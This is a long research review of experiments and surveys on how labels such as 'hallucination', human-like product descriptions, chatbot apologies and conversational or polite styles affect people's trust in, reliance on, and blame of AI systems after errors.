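Experiments have found different effects of the term "artificial intelligence" on trust. According to the trade news site Tech Monitor, participants in one experiment rated "artificial intelligence" as less trustworthy than the alternatives and "statistical model" as the most trustworthy, whereas Candrian and Scherer's participants trusted "AI" more. These results need not conflict, because the experiments differ in many ways. One asked about a hypothetical decision at work, and the other about a forecaster that people had watched for several rounds. Langer and colleagues point out that people who know nothing else about a system have to rely on whatever stands out in its description, which may be only its name. Even then, the task mattered more than the term, according to Tech Monitor.

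Most naming experiments measure opinions, but Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*. They randomly assigned 568 people to different names for an advisor and to one of two tasks, predicting stock prices or judging romantic attraction. In both tasks, people were more likely to follow advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", as measured by the weight of advice.

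This is the best evidence that a label can change reliance, and it counts against the general claim that words affect only opinions. It doesn't settle whether the label improved anyone's judgement, because weight of advice measures how far people move towards an estimate, whether the estimate is good or bad. "Algorithm" and "chatbot" also bring different products to mind, and people could reasonably expect a stock-price algorithm to forecast stock prices better than a chatbot. "Hallucination" and "mistake", by contrast, would be two names for the same false answer from the same product.

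Other results on labels are mixed. Khadpe and colleagues (2020) reported that metaphors affect how people perceive collaboration with AI. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared calling a car's AI "trustworthy" with calling it "reliable". Hou and colleagues list this experiment among those in which wording had no overall effect on people's judgements.

### Human-like descriptions of products

Much of the case against "hallucination" is that it makes a program sound like a person. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether human-like language makes people trust a product more. They invented 16 products and arranged them in eight pairs of the same type, such as two drones or two language tutors. For each product they wrote two pitches of under 80 words, one human-like and one plain. The human-like pitches used four kinds of wording:

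- thinking ("properties of a cognizer"), where the product knows, believes or decides
- agency, where it collects, monitors or chooses
- biology, where it has neurons, synapses or a neural net
- communication, where users ask it things and it tells them things in return.

Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs of products. In each pair, one product had its human-like pitch and the other had its plain one, assigned at random. Some participants had to pick the product they would trust more for their own use, some had to pick the one they thought would give its users better output, and some answered both questions.

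Overall, the wording made almost no difference. Participants picked the product described in human-like terms in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about their own use (51.0%) and in 2,529 of 4,968 choices about users in general (50.9%). If the choices were independent, the margin of error on each figure would be about 1.4 percentage points, which makes a strong general preference unlikely. Three of the four researchers, Inie, Zukerman and Bender, have since argued in print for less human-like descriptions of AI, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

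An average near 50% could result from opposite effects cancelling out, and the first of the two studies seemed to have some. Participants preferred human-like pitches for recommender systems and personal assistants, and the pitches for both used thinking words. Inie and colleagues then changed the kind of human-like wording used for each product and repeated the study with new participants. The table shows the results for what people chose for their own use, recalculated from the published counts. "Change" is how many percentage points more often people picked a product when it had the human-like pitch than when its rival did.

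| Product pair | Wording, first study | Change | Wording, second study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Thinking | +16 | Agency | +8 |
| Personal assistants | Thinking | +12 | Agency | +11 |
| Autonomous vehicles | Agency | +3 | Biology | −3 |
| Drones | Agency | −13 | Biology | −1 |
| Legal recommendations | Biology | −7 | Communication | 0 |
| Online health diagnoses | Biology | −4 | Communication | +4 |
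| AI tutors | Communication | +5 | Thinking | −6 |
| Assisted shopping | Communication | 0 | Thinking | +3 |

About 150 people saw each arrangement of a pair, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 11 points. Most of the differences were smaller. Personal assistants stand out because the preference was nearly the same size in both studies, even though the wording was of a different kind. Thinking words, which had seemed to work well for other products, gave tutors and shopping apps no reliable advantage. These results suggest that the product matters more than the type of human-like language, and the researchers interpret them the same way. For personal assistants, the preference was much weaker or absent when participants judged which product would give better output.

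One of the reported exceptions is probably due to unequal group sizes. Inie and colleagues report that, within the legal pair, people preferred the plain pitch for a system called Judy and the human-like pitch for its rival, JurisDecide. But in the first study, 177 people saw JurisDecide with its human-like pitch and only 138 saw it with its plain one. JurisDecide received 50% of the choices with the human-like pitch and 57% with the plain one, so the human-like pitch did not make people more likely to choose it.

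Age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference, and the evidence for that link is weak. It appeared only for people's own use and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The researchers ran ten such tests on their combined results, one for each pairing of five characteristics with two kinds of trust. If the tests were independent and none of the characteristics made a difference, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The pattern is also odd, because people aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred human-like pitches while people over 65 strongly preferred plain ones. These groups had only 26 and 37 people, respectively.

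Participants' comments revealed a problem with plain language. Some people trusted the plainly described product more because they had not recognised that it was AI. The plain pitch for Cameron, an email assistant, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automatic pattern matching". One person who chose Cameron wrote that they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal system because it "doesn't use neural networks", when the plain pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks".

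The experiment has limited relevance to error words, because none of the pitches mentioned an error and nobody used a product or saw any output. The forced choice also measured only relative trust, so a person who distrusted both products would still have counted as preferring one. Many participants said they had picked the lesser of two evils.

### Longer reading

Eighty words may be too few to change anyone's mind, but Hou and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages. Between January and May 2026, they recruited US residents and had four groups read excerpts from published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Each set of excerpts was edited into two versions with the same content, one that described the systems in human-like terms and one that used plain terms. The human-like version for language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think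 and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained.

Participants answered questions before and after reading, such as whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace doctors and teachers, and whether it was good for society. The researchers compared the change in each group using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can distinguish evidence that wording had no meaningful effect from data too weak to support a conclusion.

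With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no effect of wording" on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. People who had read the articles about catastrophe thought worse of AI's effect on society (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing. So people's views could change in a single session, but human-like language had very little effect on them.

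The result for language models alone is less decisive. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI would match teachers) and was inconclusive on five. The inconclusive outcomes included loss of human control and how responsible the AI itself is for harm, two of the subjects that critics of human-like language discuss most.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a chatbot conversation in their own words, and used a language model to count the human-like expressions. Even a small effect could grow if people who read human-like descriptions went on to write more of them. Reading human-like articles about language models did not increase participants' use of such expressions compared with reading plain ones, but reading the catastrophe articles seemed to. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but the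 Bayes factor they report, 2.671, is slightly smaller than one they call weak elsewhere in the paper.

The experiment did not measure trust in a chatbot's answers as one of its 13 outcomes, and it could not test the effect of years of exposure to human-like descriptions of AI. Participants had presumably read many times that AI "thinks" and "learns", so a few pages with or without such language may have made little difference to them. The researchers accept that repeated exposure could have an effect, and that even a small one could matter across a very large population.

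### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, used videos, a stronger treatment than edited text, and then tested participants' behaviour. The three videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator and style. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, another presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and the third presented them as companions that might be able to connect with people. In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

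The companion video led viewers to attribute more mental capacities to AI. Their average rating was 2.76 on a scale from one to seven, against 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking and emotions, but not for bodily capacities like feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions about the others. A new sample nine months later showed the same effect.

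Trust did not rise with these beliefs. Viewers of the companion video trusted the output of language models less (4.31 out of seven) than viewers of the tool video did (4.77), with the other two groups in between. Critics would expect the opposite if seeing a mind in the system made people trust it more. The tool video's list of useful applications may have raised trust, or the companion video may have lowered it because some people find talk of genuine connection with a chatbot creepy or silly.

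In August 2025 the researchers tested reliance with 604 new participants. After the video, each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions while looking at replies from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half of its replies contradicted themselves. In one reply, for example, Theta said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

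Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos made little difference. Agreement was 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. Each figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but not a large one.

The one exception was in how people responded to self-contradictory replies. Average agreement fell from 85% for consistent replies to 62% for self-contradictory ones, and the fall was larger, from 87% to 57%, among people who had watched the machine video. It seems plausible that learning how a model strings words together makes people quicker to notice when a reply contradicts itself. Chen and colleagues take the larger fall as a sign that describing AI as a machine can encourage useful scepticism.

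It is less clear whether this improved calibration. In the experiment, contradiction was independent of correctness, and half of the contradictory replies still gave the right answer. A participant who rejected more of them would therefore, other things being equal, reject as many right answers as wrong ones. Outside the experiment, self-contradiction may well be a better sign of error, and rejecting contradictory replies would then help. Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones on these questions. They agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, though the difference was not statistically reliable and may be explained by participants' existing misconceptions.

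The machine video also gave a lesson on text generation, with a worked example, but replacing "hallucination" with "error" in a news article teaches readers nothing about next-word prediction.

### Why beliefs may change more than reliance

Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs affect trust, trust affects intentions, and intentions affect behaviour. A word's effect can shrink at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word shifts beliefs by 0.3 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ), and that a third of this shift carries over into trust and a third of the change in trust into behaviour. Behaviour would then move by about 0.03 of a standard deviation. An experiment would need roughly 14,000 people per word for a good chance of detecting that. With a few hundred people, it could easily detect a change in beliefs but none in reliance.

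Some beliefs about a chatbot may have little to do with how much people rely on it. If a viewer of the companion video comes to think a chatbot has a trace of feeling, that gives her no particular reason to believe what it says about diving in Jamaica. Similarly, people can like a friend and believe he has a rich emotional life without trusting him to give directions.

The answer on the screen also provides much more information than a label read earlier. In the Theta experiment, a contradiction inside a reply lowered agreement by 23 points, while average agreement differed by only about two points between videos. This fits the naming experiments, where labels seem to matter most when people have little else to go on, whereas a chatbot user usually has a page of fluent and apparently relevant text.

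That text itself gives people a reason to think of the system as a person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind human-like language, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They argue that people may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a computer. If so, banning "hallucinates" from newspapers would not affect the main source of the impression, the chatbot's own conversation.

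Using a system can also weaken the effect of what people have heard about it. Chen and colleagues asked some participants about mental capacities before the Theta questions and others afterwards. Among those who had watched the companion video, ratings for thinking capacities averaged 5.83 before the task and 5.41 after it, and the tool group showed a similar drop. Eight questions to a clumsy, self-contradictory system were enough to undo part of the video's effect. A more impressive system may not do the same, since it might confirm the belief instead.

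These experiments don't rule out an effect of error words in particular. Chacon and colleagues found that a label changed how far people followed advice, and error words differ from the human-like language in the other experiments because they convey bad news. But people learn that chatbots can invent court cases whether they read that a chatbot "hallucinated" a case or "made up" the case. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the content of what people read changed their views much more than its style did, so learning about the error may well affect trust more than the word used for it.

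A direct test could separate the effect of the word from the effect of reading about errors at all. It would compare groups that read about the same error under different names with a group that reads nothing about errors. The test would need a very large sample only if the effect were tiny. Suppose people accept 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers after reading one word and 55% after reading another. Detecting that difference would take about 1,500 judgements of wrong answers per word. If each person judged ten wrong answers, that would mean 150 people per word, or probably several hundred, because one person's judgements tend to be similar. The researchers would need at least as many judgements of right answers to find out whether the second word made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more suspicious of all answers.

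## After an error, does its description change blame, forgiveness and further use?

An error word could shift blame for a false answer from the company to the machine, as critics of human-like wording argue, even if it does not change how much people rely on the chatbot. One possible reason is that the grammar gives the chatbot the role of a speaker, as in Freire and colleagues' example, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". They think such grammar may strengthen people's tendency to see a system as human-like, even if it does not cause that tendency.

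Grammar affects how people blame one another. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky. Some people read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set a tablecloth alight, while others read that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. Both groups could work out that she had caused the fire, but the first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more for the damage. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

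### Describing AI as an agent or an instrument

Petersen and Almor tested whether similar changes in grammar affect blame when an AI gives bad advice. They recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and analysed answers from the 122 who finished and could recall the story. The story was about Dr. A.I., a language model from the company Health A.I. In the "agent" version, Dr. A.I. tried to give accurate medical advice based on what it knew about its users, and then "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" for a cold. In the "instrument" version, Dr. A.I. "was designed to" give accurate advice using the company's data, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." In both versions, several people ended up in hospital and one died. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

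The average responsibility ratings barely differed between the two versions. The AI scored 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, while the company scored 72.1 and 69.3. Participants held the company slightly more responsible when the wording made the AI the agent, which is the opposite of what critics predict. But the groups were small, and the margin of error is about 12 points for the difference in the AI's ratings and 8 points for the difference in the company's, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

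Petersen and Almor also used a regression that included students' self-reported experience with AI, because averages can hide differences between participants, and that suited the ratings, many of which were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version, while students with more experience did not (p = 0.032 for this difference). This fits the idea that people who do not know how a system works are more likely to accept the view of it that the wording suggests, but a single result with this p-value is weak support.

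Petersen and Almor also conclude that the agent version made everyone hold the company less responsible, experienced students most of all. This is hard to reconcile with their statistics. The coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, so the effect should shrink or reverse as experience rises. The average ratings don't show that people held the company less responsible, either.

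Blame was more clearly associated with experience than with wording. The AI's average blame rating was 59.6 among the least experienced quarter of students and 33.8 among the most experienced quarter. But Petersen and Almor did not assign experience at random, so something else about the students may explain the gap.

Other features of the two stories also limit what the experiment can show about error words. Only the agent version contained the phrase "made an error", so the plain word "error", which many critics recommend, was part of the human-like description. The instrument version included more about the company's role. Both versions ended with families preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which would have drawn attention to the company regardless of the grammar.

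### Is blame something that moves?

Other experiments give more support to the first half of the critics' claim, that human-like descriptions increase the responsibility people assign to AI. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants assigned more responsibility to an art-making system after reading about it as an artist rather than as a tool. Petersen (2025) reports in a dissertation that agent-like language can increase an AI's perceived responsibility for both good and bad outcomes.

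But the effect does not always appear. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a study from Vanderbilt University, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose wrong medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in human terms or an AI described in mechanical terms. The two descriptions of the AI produced no significant difference in blame or trust. Participants blamed the human adviser less than the AI and trusted the human more.

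People may hold an AI responsible even when they think of it as a tool. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared car warning systems with and without AI. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the system only when the system used AI, although they regarded both kinds as tools. Readers may therefore still assign an AI much of the same blame if news articles avoid human-like verbs.

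The second half of the claim, that the company's blame falls as the machine's rises, depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Joo tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, using real cases of wrongdoing such as software that put racist tags on photographs. Some of the experiments made the AI seem more human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants blamed an AI considerably more when they saw it as having a human-like mind. They also blamed the company less, but only when they had to divide the blame between the parties instead of rating each one separately.

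Suppose a reader rates an AI's responsibility at 30 out of 100 and the company's at 70. After reading a more human-like description, she raises the AI to 50 and leaves the company at 70. If she has to divide 100 points between them in the same proportions, the company's share falls from 70 to about 58, although she still considers the company just as responsible.

The separate rating is usually the better guide to whether wording lets a company escape responsibility, because a court can order a company, but not a chatbot, to pay damages. A fall in the company's share could still matter if it affected whether journalists and politicians pursued the company or the chatbot. These experiments do not measure that, and none compares "hallucination" with another word for the same error.

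### When a chatbot apologises

Chatbots describe their own errors too, often in an apology. *Who's Sorry Now* showed 162 participants three conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong. In another, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who liked problem-solving and teamwork, and she asked whether it would have given a boy the same advice. In the third, it cited an article about mindfulness that did not exist.

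After each error, participants chose between two of three kinds of apology, both followed by the same correction. A "rote" apology was only "I'm sorry". An "explanatory" one added a cause. For the invented article, the cause was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. An "empathic" one began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged the harm, such as the time a researcher might waste looking for the article.

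Participants generally preferred an explanation to empathy, and either one to a rote apology. For the biased career advice, however, they preferred empathy, and some objected that the explanation blamed the training data for a sexist suggestion. For the invented article, they favored the explanation, but none of the preferences in that case was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

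These choices give little evidence about reliance. When participants chose an explanatory apology, about half (50.7%) said they appreciated the explanation, while only 4.5% said it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy and 0.2% that it made them more likely to use the chatbot again. A few (6.9%) thought it would help them use a chatbot better. This benefit would be the most useful for calibrated reliance, since someone who learns that the system has not checked its references has a reason to look up the next one. An apology that is only pleasant may restore trust the chatbot hasn't earned. In the experiment the correction was always right and Alice was always satisfied, whereas a real chatbot might apologise for one invented article and then supply another.

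The researchers also asked participants to comment on each error and sorted the comments by theme. A dash in the table means the paper gives no figure.

| Reaction | Wrong reservation time | Biased career advice | Invented article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust depends on future performance | 11.8% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Loss of trust | 9.2% | 15.4% | 17.5% |
| Would change how they use AI | 8.7% | – | 15.5% |
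| AI can improve | 10.3% | – | 14.4% |
| Minor error | 18.0% | 40.0% | – |
| Serious error | 9.2% | 19.0% | 8.3% |

The first row amounts to about 39 people for the invented article and 23 for the wrong time. The percentages fit a total of about 195, so they seem to include people the researchers left out of their main analysis. The category is also loose, since it includes a participant who expected further mistakes and "likely wouldn't use the chatbot again", which sounds more like a loss of trust than conditional trust.

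The table compares reactions to different errors, not to the words "hallucination", "bias" and "factual error". The statements that participants used to rate their reactions called each error "this mistake". A wrong reservation time may come from a confusion of time zones, and Alice could spot it from memory. She had to look up the article to discover that it did not exist. The career advice raised a question of fairness, and some participants did not think it was an error at all.

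Trust ratings also depended on the kind of error. Participants were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented article (p = 0.0016) or the biased advice. This is reasonable, because a chatbot that invents one reference may well invent others, while a time-zone slip is weak evidence about its other answers. Scores on a separate scale of anger and refusal to use the chatbot again did not differ reliably between the three errors.

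### How serious, when and on what task

A favourable description of an AI's ability, given before an error, can make people more forgiving, but perhaps only of small errors. In *Building Trust in AI* (Gonzalez, Amo and Das Smith, 2025), more than 300 working adults read about a workplace AI described either as highly competent or in neutral terms, then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major ones. Describing the AI as highly competent increased people's trust and their willingness to act on its advice.

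Manne (2025) reports in *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* that participants forgave small mistakes more readily when they had read that the AI was competent, but trust fell sharply after a large mistake whatever they had read. Das Smith concludes that "no amount of positive framing can recover it". This is too strong for an experiment that compared one positive description with one neutral one, and Manne's article doesn't give the size of either effect. The experiment is still useful evidence because it varied both the description and the error.

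The timing of an error can also affect trust, even when the system's overall accuracy stays the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators and watch an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or in between. The others saw no errors. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale.

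Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. The difference appeared mostly in the military task, where wrongly identifying a threat could lead to deaths.

It makes sense to trust a system less if its errors are more dangerous. It is harder to justify trusting it less because an error came late, since 13 correct answers out of 14 is the same record in any order, unless a late error is a sign that the system is getting worse. Timing by itself made little difference, with average trust at 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. The evidence that severe errors do particular damage when they come last weakened (to p = 0.08) when Freel and colleagues excluded the people who had seen no error. The experiment used an image classifier,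 so it is only indirect evidence of how people react to a chatbot's false statements.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would pay to keep using an AI tool. The study showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from written instructions. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a price at random, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants did best by bidding exactly what the chance was worth to them.

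The average bid fell as errors increased, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. But the bids did not clearly differ ($0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, p = 0.161). On a questionnaire, people who had seen easy errors lowered their expectations of AI more than those who had seen hard errors, so the questionnaire alone would have suggested an effect on use that the bids did not confirm.

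The bids also fell by less than the tool's value did. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, each chance to use it was worth an average of $0.45 after one error, $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, while the average bid fell by only six. People underbid most when the tool was most reliable, which looks like under-reliance. Some of this may have been sensible caution, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted that they could do it well.

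People can report much less trust in a chatbot when they are told that its answer is false, even when the answer itself does not change. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 people in China the same chatbot dialogue about a quantum-encryption standard. One group read that the content was false or fabricated and "constitutes hallucinated GAI [generative AI] output", while the other read that experts had confirmed it was accurate. Trust averaged 4.43 out of seven in the first group and 5.50 in the second. In the product experiment by Inie and colleagues, by contrast, human-like wording made almost no difference to trust.

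That gap of about one point can't be attributed to the word "hallucinated", because the label also stated that the answer was false and nobody saw the same statement with a different error word. Some of the gap may come from the experts' approval raising trust in the second group, but how much is unknown because no group saw the answer without a label.

### Do people who meet errors stop using chatbots?

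Surveys suggest that many people keep using chatbots after noticing errors. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small decrease and 31% a large one.

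These answers are an imperfect measure of how errors affect trust in everyday use, because the survey showed participants an example of a hallucination and some apparently lost trust when they saw it. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Participants who reported unchanged trust did not necessarily trust AI much, since some had been sceptical from the start.

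Regular users also seem to be aware of errors. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. After adjustment for familiarity and attitudes, users and non-users did not differ significantly in how likely they were to think that it makes mistakes often. Compared with people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, those who were very familiar with it had about 2.6 times the odds of thinking so, but also about 2.3 times the odds of placing high trust in its results. People can evidently know that a system often makes mistakes and still trust much of what it produces.

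Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention*, analysed 426 questionnaires and found that people who saw a greater risk of misinformation had a stronger intention to stop using generative AI. However, people who intend to stop may not do so, and the same questionnaire measured both perceived risk and intention.

Correlations of this kind can't show whether errors reduce use, partly because people who use a chatbot more will meet more errors. Suppose one person asks 100 questions a week and another asks five, and 10% of the answers are wrong. The first meets ten errors a week and the second one every two weeks. Even if errors made the first person cut back by a fifth, she would still ask 80 questions and meet eight errors. In a survey, the person who met more errors would still be the one who used the chatbot more, even though errors had reduced her use.

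Surveys also miss errors that people don't notice. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) includes a question about how often people had received false or inaccurate responses in the past 30 days. Someone who accepts every answer might truthfully reply "never", while someone who checks carefully will report many errors from the same chatbot. If careful people also use chatbots less, errors will seem to have reduced their use, even when they were cautious before they found any.

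Studies can also easily miss people who have given up chatbots. Ryser and colleagues asked only current users about errors, so anyone who had quit in disgust could not report a loss of trust. Statistical adjustment can't correct for their absence, and it can bias the results. Kelley and colleagues adjusted for how useful people found generative AI, but if errors make it seem less useful and people therefore use it less, that adjustment removes part of the effect of errors on use.

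In experiments, researchers avoid most of these problems by choosing who sees which errors, but they usually measure opinions after a brief encounter. In *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, participants rated a shopping chatbot's service lower when it produced more false information. Customers who rate a chatbot poorly may still use it, however. The same paper cites earlier research in which many consumers chose AI-generated travel plans that contained errors, because they thought AI was more impartial and gave more personal advice.

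Total use may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Such a person might use ChatGPT as often as before but stop asking it about visas.

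## Do general warnings help users catch fluent wrong answers?

General warnings can help people catch a chatbot's errors, but the most detailed test found only a small benefit. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), people who saw a warning were better at telling true answers from false ones, but they still missed about two-thirds of the subtle errors. The notice under a chat box is the same for every answer, so it doesn't show which answers are wrong. To find the errors, readers have to rely on what they already know or are willing to look up, and the chatbot's style may affect how carefully they read.

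### Why errors go unnoticed

Nahar and colleagues showed 419 adults in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions with answers written by ChatGPT. Six answers were true, and the researchers had ChatGPT put a subtle error into another six and a glaring error into the other six. One question asked what colour the sun is when seen from space. The true answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the glaringly false one was neon green, with the added claim that space agencies were keeping the colour secret. Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

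Participants who saw no warning identified 25% of the subtle errors and 48% of the glaring ones. They had to rate the accuracy of every answer, so they had more reason to look for errors than someone planning a trip or finishing an essay. People probably notice fewer errors in ordinary use.

When asked why they had judged answers false, 71% of participants mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% mentioned logical errors and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. Many chatbot errors are neither illogical nor contrary to common sense. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, for example, only a reader who knows the right year or looks it up will notice.

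An agreeable style may make wrong answers harder to catch. Researchers at Purdue University tested ChatGPT on 517 programming questions and found misinformation in 52% of its answers. People were still inclined to trust it because it was polite and well-spoken, according to Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024). But ChatGPT's answers were also wordier than those of human programmers, so this comparison can't separate the effects of politeness, fluency and length. Separating them requires an experiment that changes the style of an answer but keeps its content the same.

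### Conversational and warm chatbots

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people more likely to trust false information. They told 477 participants they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set and received a false answer, in a style that was either more or less conversational. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

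Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. A conversational style makes this assumption less likely to come to mind. Sundar also suggests that an answer written for one person's exact question seems tailored to that person (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

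This result contrasts with most experiments on human-like descriptions of AI, which found little or no effect on trust. People in those experiments read or watched something about a system, whereas here the system itself used the human-like language. The difference in results supports Freire and colleagues' argument that a chatbot's own conversation does more than newspaper vocabulary to make it seem like a person, but only indirectly, because the experiments also differed in their subjects and measures of trust.

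A chatbot's warm style can affect what people do with an answer as well as how much they say they trust it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and also had fact-checking tools. A warm style led them to agree more often with the chatbot's wrong answers.

### Can politeness make people more careful?

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that politeness made students less susceptible to a chatbot's wrong answers, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. They gave 196 students a hard quiz of 30 four-option questions. Some students had no help. The others saw a simulated chatbot's answer to each question, in either a neutral or a polite style, and nine of the 30 answers were wrong. The polite style added phrases such as "With respect" to text that otherwise read like an encyclopedia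 entry.

The researchers analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates two things that an acceptance rate combines. "Sensitivity" is how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones, and "response bias" is how readily the person accepts answers of either kind. In the earlier example, a warning that turned User A into User C would change only response bias, while one that turned User A into User B would have to improve sensitivity.

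Pak and colleagues report that students with the polite chatbot were more sensitive and more cautious. The published difference in sensitivity is tiny, 0.80 against 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the calculation seems to contain a mistake, and correcting it makes the difference larger.

The paper defines its "hits" (0.62 for the polite group) and "false alarms" (0.20) in two ways, and only one fits the students' scores. A note to the results defines them as shares of all 30 questions, which is consistent with the polite group's average score of 69%. Elsewhere, the paper describes them as the shares of the chatbot's right and wrong answers that students accepted. By that definition, the polite group would have got about 13 of the 21 questions on which the chatbot was right and at most 7.2 of the other nine, for a total of 67%. The table gives acceptance rates recalculated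 using the definition in the note.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 83% | 67% |
| Gap between the two rates | 8 points | 22 points |
| Quiz score | 68% | 69% |

On these figures, the polite style reduced over-reliance by about 17 percentage points and increased under-reliance by only about three. The quiz score hardly changed, partly because a student who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one among three other options. Students without a chatbot scored only 39%, so most had little knowledge to rely on. A student who copied every chatbot answer would have scored 70%, slightly more than either group's average.

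Students rated the polite chatbot's answers as more mentally demanding (4.7 against 3.8 out of ten), so Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite phrases drew more attention to the text. Alternatively, the polite wording may have changed the meaning of some false answers. In the published example, the chatbot names an invented Italian immigrant as the designer of Hearst Castle in California. The neutral version is confident, but the polite one ends by saying the matter "warrants polite further inquiry", which a reader could reasonably take as a sign of doubt. The polite version of the true answer, which names the architect Julia Morgan, contains nothing similar. If many of the false answers changed in this way, students may have been responding to hedging rather than to politeness.

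Treating a friendly manner as a safety feature would therefore be risky. The formal, slightly stiff phrase "With respect" may slow readers down, while a warm, chatty answer may encourage them to read on. The experiments did not compare the two styles directly.

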